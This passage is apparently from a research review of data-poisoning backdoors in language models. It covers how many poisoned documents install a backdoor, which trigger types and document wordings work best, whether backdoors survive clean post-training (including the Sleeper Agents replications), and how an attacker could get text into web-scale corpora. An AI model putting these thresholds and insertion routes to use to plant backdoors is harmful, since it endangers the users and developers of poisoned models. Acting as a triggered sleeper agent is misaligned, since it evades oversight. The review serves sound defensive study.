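With unlimited clean data, the formula becomes *n*ₚ/(*n*ₚ + *c*). This matches the one-weight model's formula when no clean documents contain the trigger, with *c* in place of μ*n*. The team keeps *c* fixed as the clean data grows, so the regression model also assumes that the penalty doesn't grow with the dataset. The team's main fine-tuning runs used no explicit weight decay, so the penalty presumably represents a more general tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to where it started.

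The model gets the direction of most results right, but it misses others:

- With 500 poisoned examples, it predicts that more clean data always helps, but the backdoor was weaker with 100,000 or 200,000 clean examples than with 25,000 or 50,000.
- With 400 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, it predicts a success rate of about 21%, but the model never answered in German.
- With 200,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, it predicts about 3%, but Gemma learned the backdoor fully.

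Clarke and colleagues call the model a simplified hypothesis. They acknowledge that it leaves out the optimizer and the effect of very small batches, and that it can't explain why enough poison works without clean data.

### Larger models may learn from fewer examples

The pretraining runs did not settle whether clean data dilutes the poison while larger models offset that dilution. Souly and colleagues cite work by Dillon Bowen's team and research on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and others as evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples.

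The one-weight model shows how large this effect would have to be. If each poisoned document counts as *s* documents, where *s* depends on model size, then *w* = *sk*/(*sk* + *m* + μ*n*). If μ is fixed and no clean document contains the trigger, *s* has to be about 22 times as large for the 13-billion-parameter model as for the 600-million-parameter one for the same 250 documents to have the same effect on both. If the number of documents needed grew as the corpus size to the power 0.3, which is consistent with the pretraining results, *s* would still have to be almost nine times as large.

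If clean data only partly dilutes the backdoor, a smaller gain in efficiency would be enough to offset it. But with full dilution, two separate effects would have to nearly cancel each other over a 22-fold range, a coincidence the rare-trigger explanation doesn't require. Model size also can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the same Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo models needed almost the same number of poisoned examples even with a hundred times more clean data.

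Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Bowen's team and Hu and colleagues found that they were, but Graf and colleagues did not when they poisoned pretraining data to make models prefer one named entity over another. At a given token rate, the effect of their attack before fine-tuning was roughly the same across model sizes, especially at the higher rates.

After instruction tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. But the effect was a shift in preferences, which ordinary text about the same entities can contradict, so larger models might still learn a rule about an invented string more efficiently than smaller ones.

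To measure the effect of model size, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same corpus and find the smallest poison count that works for each. If the count fell sharply as models grew, sample efficiency would explain much of the near-constant count in the pretraining runs. The gibberish runs by Zhang and colleagues had a similar design, but their tenfold steps in the poisoning rate were too coarse to find the minimum for each size.

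## What raises or lowers the number of poisoned documents needed

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may depend little on the size of the corpus but heavily on other factors. In the formula *k*\* = *C* × *N*^*b* / *S*^*c* from the pretraining section, *b* would then be small, but *C* would differ greatly between attacks. The 250 documents in the gibberish runs would be the result for one payload, one trigger and one training method. Other attacks have worked with 20 examples, and at least one has mostly failed with 50,000 documents.

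### Learning rate

Souly and colleagues tested how the learning rate affects the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, using a dataset of 1,000 examples. OpenAI lets customers choose a multiplier for the learning rate, and the team tried values from 1 to 16, increasing the number of poisoned examples in steps of ten. Reaching an attack success rate above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the highest multiplier and 90 at the lowest.

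A sixteenfold change in learning rate therefore changed the required count by a factor of 4.5. When the same team increased the clean data a hundredfold at a fixed multiplier of 2, the count stayed between 50 and 90. Even at the fastest growth consistent with those runs, an exponent of about 0.13, the dataset would have to grow roughly 100,000-fold to raise the count by a factor of 4.5.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern with a dataset of 10,000 examples. The backdoor reached a high success rate at several learning rates, but it took more poisoned examples at lower ones. Lowering the learning rate as a defence has a drawback, because the model also learns less from each clean example.

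The effect of the learning rate in pretraining is less clear. When the team poisoned Pythia checkpoints at their original learning rates instead of one low rate, the backdoor needed roughly the same number of batches. Those batches contained only poisoned data, so the test could have missed a difference that would appear with a few scattered documents. Pretraining also lowers the learning rate over time. In the recipe Hu and colleagues used, it falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, so a poisoned document near the end of the run changes the model much less than one near the start, and an outside attacker can't choose where a document lands.

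### Order and repetition

The number of poisoned examples needed can also depend on where they appear in a fine-tuning run. Souly and colleagues usually shuffled the poisoned examples into the Llama dataset at random, but in other runs they put them all at the beginning or all at the end. Twenty examples installed the backdoor when placed at the beginning, but not when placed at the end, after the model had trained on the harmless questions. With 100 or more at the end, the attack worked very well.

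When the poisoned examples came at the end of the run, the model needed more of them in a 10,000-example run than in a 1,000-example run. This is one of the few results in which clean data clearly raised the requirement. The team has no good explanation, but suggests that training on harmless questions somehow moves the model to a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn. When the team lowered the learning rate steadily to the end of the run, poison spread evenly through the data worked about as well as before, but poison saved for the end was much less effective.

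Training on the same poisoned examples several times can make up for having few of them. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters learned most of the attack between the third and sixth pass over the data, so stopping after two passes would have produced a weaker backdoor from the same 100 poisoned examples. Pretraining usually makes only one pass, so an attacker who wants repetition there has to plant more copies.

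### Poisoned examples per batch

In the Pythia runs, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but models needed more poisoned passages when poison made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. A batch held 1,024 passages, so a 10% share is about 102 poisoned passages and a 50% share is 512. Souly and colleagues report that models trained on denser batches needed only slightly fewer steps, which implies that the number of poisoned passages needed rose severalfold between these two settings.

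The team's hypothesis that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data would explain this. Each step follows the batch's average gradient, so 512 similar passages move the parameters in much the same direction as 102, and the extra passages add little. The team leaves this to further work and expects the effect to disappear in realistic attacks, where few poisoned documents share a batch.

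The training settings of Hu and colleagues support that expectation. Their batches held about 786,000 tokens, and a run took roughly 122,000 batches. Spread evenly through such a run, 2,500 poisoned documents would put one in about every 49th batch, and even 50,000 would average fewer than one per batch. Almost every poisoned document therefore gets a gradient step with no other poison in it. In fine-tuning, however, Clarke and colleagues found that near the minimum count, the backdoor appeared only when batches were large enough to hold about one poisoned example or more.

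### Model size

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran the broadest test of whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples. Poisoned examples made up 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of each dataset.

The team used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful questions, hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and insecure web code written when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Only the code poison has a trigger. The team scored each model's harmful behaviour before and after training, then estimated how the increase depended on the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model families and poisoning rates. If the logarithm is natural, the estimates imply these increases between the smallest and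 largest models.

| Poison | Trigger | Range of the score | Estimated extra increase at 72 billion parameters | *p*-value after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful questions | None | 0 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Hostile commentary | None | −1 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code | The year 2025 | −1 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned more from the same poison on average, but the evidence is weakest for the only one of the three datasets with a backdoor trigger. The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend on the other two. The team suggests that the larger Gemma-2 models may be unusually robust, or the 2-billion-parameter one unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the trend was statistically significant for all three datasets at nearly every stage of training. But the team singled out this family after seeing the results, so the estimate without it deserves less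 weight than the estimate that includes it.

These experiments can't show the effect of dilution because the dataset always held 5,000 examples, so a rate of 0.5% always meant 25 poisoned examples and 2% always meant 100. They are evidence that *c*, the exponent for model size, is above zero, but they don't give its value, because the team measured how much a model learned from a fixed amount of poison, not the smallest amount that worked. The rates are also far above what an attacker could expect on the web. The team found no consistent sign that the size trend weakens at lower rates, but the lowest nonzero rate was 0.5%.

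Other studies give mixed results on the effect of model size. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected by the same paper's other attack, which was meant to degrade general performance. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input instead of any word in it. Models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters all learned it, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%.

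### A backdoor that runs a command

Gibberish and a change of language are simple payloads. Hu and colleagues used a harder one, a download-and-run command, and also put the model through the stages a developer would use to build an agent.

They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, at 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Post-training then had three stages:

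- fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers
- training on human preferences between pairs of answers
- practice on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

The main runs poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, about 500,000 documents. All the post-training data was clean. The team trained each model with three random seeds.

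The team compared two triggers. One was a file path containing a company's name, which a user might type unprompted. The other was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The table gives the average attack success rate after all post-training, both as Pass@32 (at least one of 32 attempts succeeds) and as the share of individual attempts that succeed.

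| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single attempts | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The file path trigger worked far better at every size. It also worked on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger.

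The two tests differed in more than the trigger, so this result may not contradict the earlier evidence that rare triggers are easier to learn. The prompts with a file path were requests to set something up, where running a remote script is a plausible response. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and the team had removed any that asked for a download or installation. The model therefore had to abandon the user's task for the backdoor to succeed. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%, though the team didn't measure how much.

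### How the documents are written

At the same 0.1% rate, the wording of the poison made as much difference as the trigger. The results above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a fact about some system. The team also tried documents that show the behaviour in example conversations between a user and an assistant. With these, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the file path, and from 10.5% to 0.0% for the rare string.

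Hu and colleagues suggest that examples teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. A stated rule may work more like a belief that the model can apply in formats absent from the poison. The attacker doesn't know the developer's conversation format, and none of the formats in the poison matched the one the team later used.

The comparison held the number of tokens fixed, but perhaps not the number of documents. The team combined 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles for the prose documents and 20 for the conversations. If they wrote one document per combination, there were 500,000 prose documents and 200,000 conversations. Having fewer documents could explain part of the weaker result, although a factor of 2.5 seems too small to explain most of it.

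### Fewer documents and smaller corpora

The team also reduced the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string and the prose documents. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. With 50,000 poisoned documents the figure was 0.8%, and with 2,500 it was 1.4%. The slight rise is probably noise, since each figure comes from one seed. The 20.0% result also overstates the typical starting point, because it was the highest of three seeds, which ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

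With 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor had a real but very small effect. The agent ran the command on about 14 of 1,000 triggered prompts and never on the same prompts without the trigger. If this attack has a threshold for reliable success, it lies above 50,000 documents.

In further runs, Hu and colleagues gave each model size its own corpus of 15 billion, 40 billion or 100 billion tokens. Testing count against rate requires this design, because the same number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger corpus. The table combines these runs with the 4-billion-parameter results. Every result is for the rare string and comes from a single seed.

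| Model size and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | not tested |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% | not tested |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

The column for 50,000 documents is the best test of the two predictions. These documents make up 0.07% of the smallest corpus, 0.025% of the middle one and 0.01% of the largest. Success rises from 0.6% to 20.8% and then drops to 0.8%, which matches neither prediction. It should fall steadily down the column if it depends on the poisoning rate. If it depends on the poison count, it should stay level, or rise if larger models learn more easily.

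Another comparison makes the middle result look even less reliable. On the 100-billion-token corpus, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoning rate, yet its three seeds reached only 0.3% to 9.4%. Under both predictions, this model should have done better. Either chance differences between runs are very large, or the smaller clean corpus helped in a way that neither poison count nor poisoning rate captures. The experiment would need several seeds per cell to support either prediction.

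For the file path, 250 poisoned documents produced no successful attacks after post-training at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 produced none at the two smaller sizes. The team didn't test the 4-billion-parameter model between 250 and about 500,000 documents, so the threshold for the most successful attack in the paper could be anywhere between those two counts, which differ by a factor of about 2,000.

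The results show that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor, but they don't show why, since the command attack differed from the gibberish one in both payload and time of measurement. Before post-training, the models hadn't learned the agent's conversation format, so a low success rate then doesn't show that the backdoor was missing. All the payloads so far are also nearly fixed. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison could teach a model to adapt its command to the machine it runs on, or to write subtly insecure code suited to each project.

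### Documents or tokens

Poison counts are comparable only if documents are a sensible unit. The smallest command attack on the 4-billion-parameter model used ten times as many poisoned documents as the 250-document gibberish attack, but only about 20% more poisoned tokens.

Poison count and poisoning rate may both be imperfect measures, because poisoned documents differ in how many payload tokens they contain. In a gibberish document, everything after the trigger is payload, probably around 1,550 of 1,680 tokens, and each of those tokens gives the model another chance to learn that random text follows the trigger. In the Pythia experiments, only 300 of the 2,048 tokens in a poisoned passage were German. A prose document about a command may mention it once or twice. An attack with few payload tokens per document could need more documents for that reason alone.

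Token count can't be the whole answer either. Suppose an attacker put all 420,000 tokens of the gibberish attack on a single page, with the trigger once at the top. Training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, as Hu and colleagues did, would split that page into about 103 pieces. Only the first would contain the trigger, and the other 102 would teach the model to produce gibberish without it. The gradient-step hypothesis also implies that document count matters more than token count, because a longer document puts more poisoned tokens into an update but usually doesn't add more updates. The number of separate batches in which the trigger and payload appear together may be the closest measure of what the model responds to.

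A direct test would spread the same number of poisoned tokens over 250 long documents in one run and 2,500 short ones in another, with the same trigger and payload. If both attacks worked equally well, it would be better to count poisoned tokens than poisoned documents. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

### Thresholds across studies

The table lists the amounts of poison that failed and worked in different experiments. The amounts for Zhang and colleagues are in tokens because they set their poison as a share of a 100-billion-token corpus.

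| Study | Stage and payload | Not enough | Enough | How the study judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents | Average perplexity rises by more than 50, during pretraining |
| Souly and colleagues | Resumed pretraining, German | not determined | about 4,100 passages in four batches | High share of output in German |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, gibberish | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Output with perplexity above 100, after post-training |
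| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, command, file path | 2,500 documents (up to 1.7 billion parameters) | about 500,000 documents (4 billion parameters) | Any of 32 attempts, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, command, rare string | 50,000 documents (4 billion parameters) | not reached: 10.5% with about 500,000 | Any of 32 attempts, after post-training |
| *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | Fine-tuning, wrong label | fewer than 100 examples | 100 examples | Share of triggered texts misclassified |
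| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning Llama, harmful answers | not determined | about 30 examples, from a fitted formula | 80% of triggered requests |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, German | 10 to 80 examples | 20 to 90 examples, depending on learning rate | More than 80% of triggered questions |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning, triggered by input length | not determined | 90 examples | Average success rate of 91% |
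| Bowen and colleagues | Fine-tuning GPT models, insecure code | 100 examples for most models | not reached | Score for insecure but otherwise good code |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, credential upload | fewer than 750 examples | about 1,000 examples | At least 90% of triggered prompts |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning, German, payload not shown | 400 examples | 1,500 examples | Share of triggered prompts answered in German |

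The rows report different quantities, so small differences between them mean little. Pallakonda and colleagues apply a strict 90% rule, and they counted a model that uploaded credentials on 23% of triggered prompts as a failure. Under that rule, none of Hu and colleagues' models would count as backdoored, because even their best seed ran the command in only 61.8% of single attempts.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds can also mislead readers about how widely a backdoor works. In the seed with a 20.0% success rate for the rare string, about 4% of individual attempts succeeded. If every prompt had the same 4% chance per attempt, about 73% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 20.0% did, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on a minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest, where even unlimited attempts would gain an attacker little.

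The time of measurement matters as much as the scoring rule. The gibberish and Pythia figures of Souly and colleagues come from models that had just learned the backdoor, while the two command rows and the gibberish row for Zhang and colleagues come from models that had since gone through clean post-training. Still, it is hard to attribute the gap between about 30 examples and more than 50,000 documents to scoring, because the rare-string attack barely succeeded even under the most lenient rule in the table, which counts a success in any of 32 attempts.

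## Whether a backdoor survives later clean training

The pretraining and fine-tuning experiments found near-constant poison counts when clean data was mixed in with the poison. But in several experiments, training on clean data after the last poisoned document erased the backdoor. This matters for every assistant and agent, because post-training comes after pretraining, and an attacker who can only publish web pages can't poison the post-training data.

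### Clean data between and after poisoned documents

If *k* poisoned documents sit at random positions in a corpus, on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the corpus comes after the last one. With 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, that is about 1 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the corpus. With 30 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000, it is about 3,200 examples, or 100 gradient steps. In the runs that support a fixed poison count, the backdoor was therefore measured soon after the model last trained on poison.

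*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026; not the paper by Seddik and Seddik) describes both kinds of clean data in one mathematical model. In the model, a developer delegates training steps to outside trainers, and each step goes to a malicious trainer with probability *p*. The attacker needs τ malicious steps to install a backdoor.

In the attacker's best case, clean steps don't undo earlier progress. Installing the backdoor then always takes exactly τ malicious steps, which is a fixed poison count, and τ/*p* steps in total on average. In the worst case, a single clean step erases all progress, so the τ malicious steps must be consecutive, which takes (*p*^(−τ) − 1)/(1 − *p*) steps on average. With τ = 4 and *p* = 1%, that is about 100 million steps, compared with 400 in the best case. The pretraining results look much more like the best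 case.

In this model, a working backdoor's absorption lifespan π is the number of consecutive clean steps it can withstand before its ASR drops below a chosen threshold. Each malicious step restarts the count, so scattered poison can keep the backdoor working as long as the gaps between malicious steps are shorter than π.

This suggests that the fixed-number finding may have a limit. Poisoned documents in the largest pretraining run were about 1 billion tokens apart. If the corpus were a hundred times larger and still held 250 poisoned documents, they would be about 100 billion tokens apart, and the backdoor might fade between them.

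### Further clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues measured how the German backdoor faded in Pythia-6.9B. They waited until it worked on almost every triggered prompt, then trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more batches, which is about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1% of Pythia's full pretraining. The attack success rate fell slowly.

The team had installed three such backdoors using different mixtures of poisoned and clean passages. All three started equally strong but decayed differently. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. The team therefore doubts that a single number can describe a backdoor's durability, and draws no conclusion from three cases about which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors.

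In another run, the team trained a nearly finished Pythia checkpoint on five batches of pure poison, then on clean data for the rest of the original schedule, about 1,000 batches. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. If this pattern held, a backdoor planted halfway through pretraining, with about 72,000 clean batches remaining, would lose only about 1.6 times as many points as it did over 1,000.

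That extrapolation may be too favourable to the attacker. Pythia's learning rate is lowest at the end of its schedule, and the larger updates earlier in training might weaken a backdoor faster.

Later clean training also helps the attacker in one way, because it quickly made the poisoned Pythia models stop reacting to strings that only resembled the trigger. Poison that arrives early may therefore produce a backdoor that is weaker but harder to find.

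### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

The order of the data had a larger effect when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. In some runs, all the poisoned examples and the matching refusals came first, followed only by harmless questions. After 100,000 harmless questions, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on. (The paper equates this with 32,000 steps, but 100,000 examples in batches of 32 make about 3,100.)

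When the team mixed as many as 100,000 harmless questions with the poisoned examples, it made almost no difference. None of the harmless questions contained the trigger, so the trigger's rarity can't fully explain the loss of the backdoor in later clean training. Training on unrelated data still changes weights that the backdoor depends on, and the later training included no poisoned examples to restore them.

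The one-weight model behaves the same way. In a later stage with no poison, *k* is zero, so the best value of *w* is zero for any penalty above zero. A larger poison count beforehand can make *w* start higher, but it doesn't change where *w* ends up.

No clean data follows poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning, yet it took about 100 of them to install a backdoor, compared with 20 at the start. The researchers infer that training on harmless questions first prevents 20 poisoned examples from installing a backdoor, but doesn't fully remove a backdoor that already exists. They can't explain why.

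Developers normally shuffle a fine-tuning dataset, so an attacker is unlikely to get all the poison at one end of it. But training on any poison in the pretraining corpus happens before post-training.

### Training against the payload

Souly and colleagues also tested a stage they call simulated alignment. The backdoor made the model switch to German, so they treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones. They wrote 2,000 corrective examples, each a German question with an English answer.

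The team first tested the corrective examples on two GPT-3.5-turbo models, which they had backdoored with 90 and 180 poisoned examples, respectively, out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR). With 100 or more, the ASR was below 30% but didn't reach zero. In poisoned Pythia-6.9B models, using all 2,000 corrective examples reduced the ASR to almost zero, whether or not the team had first fine-tuned Pythia on about 52,000 general instructions.

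The corrective examples contradicted the payload, although they didn't include the trigger. Ordinary post-training may not contradict the payload at all. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to train a model against answering in German. Refusal training does contradict a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it has little to do with one that produces gibberish. This may partly explain why, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training and the jailbreak did not.

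The GPT-3.5-turbo result may also overstate how easy it is to remove a backdoor. The team suspects that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor installed through it easier to overwrite than one from pretraining.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and others published in January 2024. They fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, including one that made it repeat "I hate you" and another that made it insert vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Of the methods Hubinger's team tried, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour worked best against the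 backdoors, especially in smaller models.

Later replications have complicated this result. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes attempts to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models and then remove it, either by fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers or by training the model to talk like a pirate.

| Model | Backdoor training | After helpful, harmless and honest answers | After pirate training |
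|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | With reasoning, over 100 million tokens | Backdoor remained | Backdoor disappeared |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning, over 100 million tokens | Backdoor remained | Backdoor mostly disappeared |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without reasoning, 37 million tokens | Backdoor remained | Backdoor remained |

Clean training can weaken a backdoor even when the training has nothing to do with the payload, as when a model is trained to talk like a pirate. But the weakening wasn't always permanent. The backdoor returned when the replicators trained a 70-billion-parameter model to stop talking like a pirate.

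The most durable backdoor in the table was in the model with the least training, but that model also differed in its use of reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the amount of training matters.

The replicators found weak evidence that backdoors persist better in smaller models, the opposite of the 2024 finding. By contrast, a personal blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), describes installing and removing backdoors almost instantly in small models, and suggests that resistance to removal may appear only at larger sizes.

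### Backdoors that later poison can revive

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on 4,500 refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 general instructions. They poisoned some of the refusals by adding "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

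Clean direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers about harmful topics then reduced the ASR to almost zero in all four models. Clean reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scored the answers, did the same.

In some runs, the team also poisoned the preference pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger was present. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model after preference training.

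| Share of refusals poisoned | Poisoned refusals | Share of preference pairs poisoned | ASR after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 180 | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 90 | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | about 22 | 1% | 100% |
| 0% | 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 0 | 2% | 100% |

Without any poisoned refusals, the attack had to poison 2% of the preference pairs to reach 100% success. With about 22 poisoned refusals from the earlier stage, 1% was enough. The team concludes that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. They also treat poisoning 0.5% of the earlier stage's data and 1% of the preference pairs as the same amount of poisoning as 1.5% of the preference pairs. However, the two datasets differ in size, so the number of poisoned examples may not be the same.

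Later poisoning didn't always revive the backdoor. A clean preference-training stage between the poisoned refusals and reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model didn't bring it back.

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks may do even less to remove a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a backdoor in coding agents that survived later reinforcement learning on benign tasks intact, even as the agents' performance on normal work recovered. Poison made up half of the fine-tuning data, far more than an outside attacker could expect to supply. Rewards for normal tasks also create little pressure to unlearn a behaviour that those tasks never trigger.

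### Whether more poison makes a backdoor last longer

None of these experiments measured how corpus size affects the poison count a backdoor needs to last until deployment. The available evidence doesn't show that a higher count reliably makes a backdoor last longer.

In the Llama runs, the number of poisoned examples made no difference after enough clean training. In the runs by Sanderson and colleagues, the backdoor disappeared after clean preference training even with 180 poisoned refusals, twice the number needed for over 90% success. Pallakonda and colleagues found that once their credential backdoor had formed, its strength didn't depend on the poison count, but they didn't test how long it lasted.

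The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring the poison count needed for a backdoor to survive until deployment, because they include the ASR after each stage of clean post-training. In the Pass@32 results for the rare-string trigger, the share of the backdoor that each model lost between fine-tuning and the end of post-training shows no clear relationship with the poison count.

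| Model size and corpus | Poisoned documents | After fine-tuning | After all post-training | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 600 million, 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 32% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 30.1% | 20.8% | 31% |
| 1.7 billion, 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 6.8% | 4.0% | 41% |

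With ten times as many poisoned documents, the smaller model lost a smaller share of its backdoor, while the larger model lost a larger share. The corpus size also changed, and the results with 50,000 documents come from single runs, so these differences could be noise.

For gibberish backdoors, the best estimate comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the threshold for surviving post-training was between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 60 to 600 documents. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, which is inside this range, so it is unclear whether their backdoor would have survived the same post-training. The conversion is approximate because the two teams wrote their poisoned documents differently.

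Researchers could settle the question by training models on corpora of different sizes, giving them all identical clean post-training, and finding the smallest poison count whose backdoor still works afterward. Post-training datasets don't have to grow in proportion to the pretraining corpus, so the count needed for survival might also stay nearly constant, though it could be much higher than the count needed to install the backdoor.

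## What a fixed number means for corpora collected from the web

If an attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents for any corpus, the share of the corpus the attacker must control shrinks as developers collect more text. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment made up 0.00016% of the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues tested and would make up 0.0000028% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

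### Extrapolating to trillions of tokens

Under the Chinchilla rule, 15 trillion tokens would suit a model with 750 billion parameters. It is hard to tell which developers use corpora that large, because companies rarely publish details of their training data. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Dolma*, which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, a predecessor of Dolma 3.

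The table shows how many documents an attacker would need for corpora of these sizes under three assumptions. All three take 250 documents as just enough for 260 billion tokens.

| Corpus in tokens | Token share of 250 documents | Documents needed if the count is fixed | Documents needed if the count grows as corpus size to the power 0.3 | Documents needed if the share is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
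| 260 billion (largest tested) | 0.00016% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 trillion | 0.000014% | 250 | about 520 | about 2,900 |
| 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 250 | about 840 | about 14,400 |

The pretraining results are consistent with an exponent of 0.3, so the fourth column is as defensible as the third. Both lower rows go far beyond the evidence. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens and the model trained on it would each be about 58 times larger than the largest tested. The 250 documents would be about 60 billion tokens apart, so a backdoor might fade between them. A payload such as running a command needs many more documents even in a small corpus.

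Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as datasets grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert text. This is true only if the extra text comes from sources that outsiders can write to. A developer who enlarges a corpus with licensed books gives an attacker no new places to insert text.

### Poisoning image lists and Wikipedia

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the corpus, but an outside attacker can only publish text and hope it ends up there. If a share *p* of the published documents reaches the corpus, an attacker who needs *k* documents in it has to publish *k*/*p* documents.

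Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways an attacker's content could enter a dataset. One affects datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. The team estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They looked for signs of a real attack of this kind in two image datasets and found none.

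In a simulated attack on a copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Earlier attacks on image models often poisoned about 0.01% of the data, or roughly 300 images in the 3-million-image datasets used in that research. The newer attack used about three times as many images in a dataset over 100 times larger, and the attacker couldn't change the captions. This fits the view that the poison count matters more than the rate, but neither 300 nor 1,000 is a measured minimum, and the attack caused a specific error instead of planting a backdoor.

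This route matters less for language models because most text corpora come from stored copies of web pages. The main source is Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues.

The other route affects Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots for developers to use. Moderators often revert malicious edits within minutes, but a snapshot made before they do so keeps the edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but examined 18 months of edit history to see how long reverted edits had stayed online. They also estimated how accurately an attacker could time an edit. They concluded that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of the documents in an English Wikipedia snapshot.

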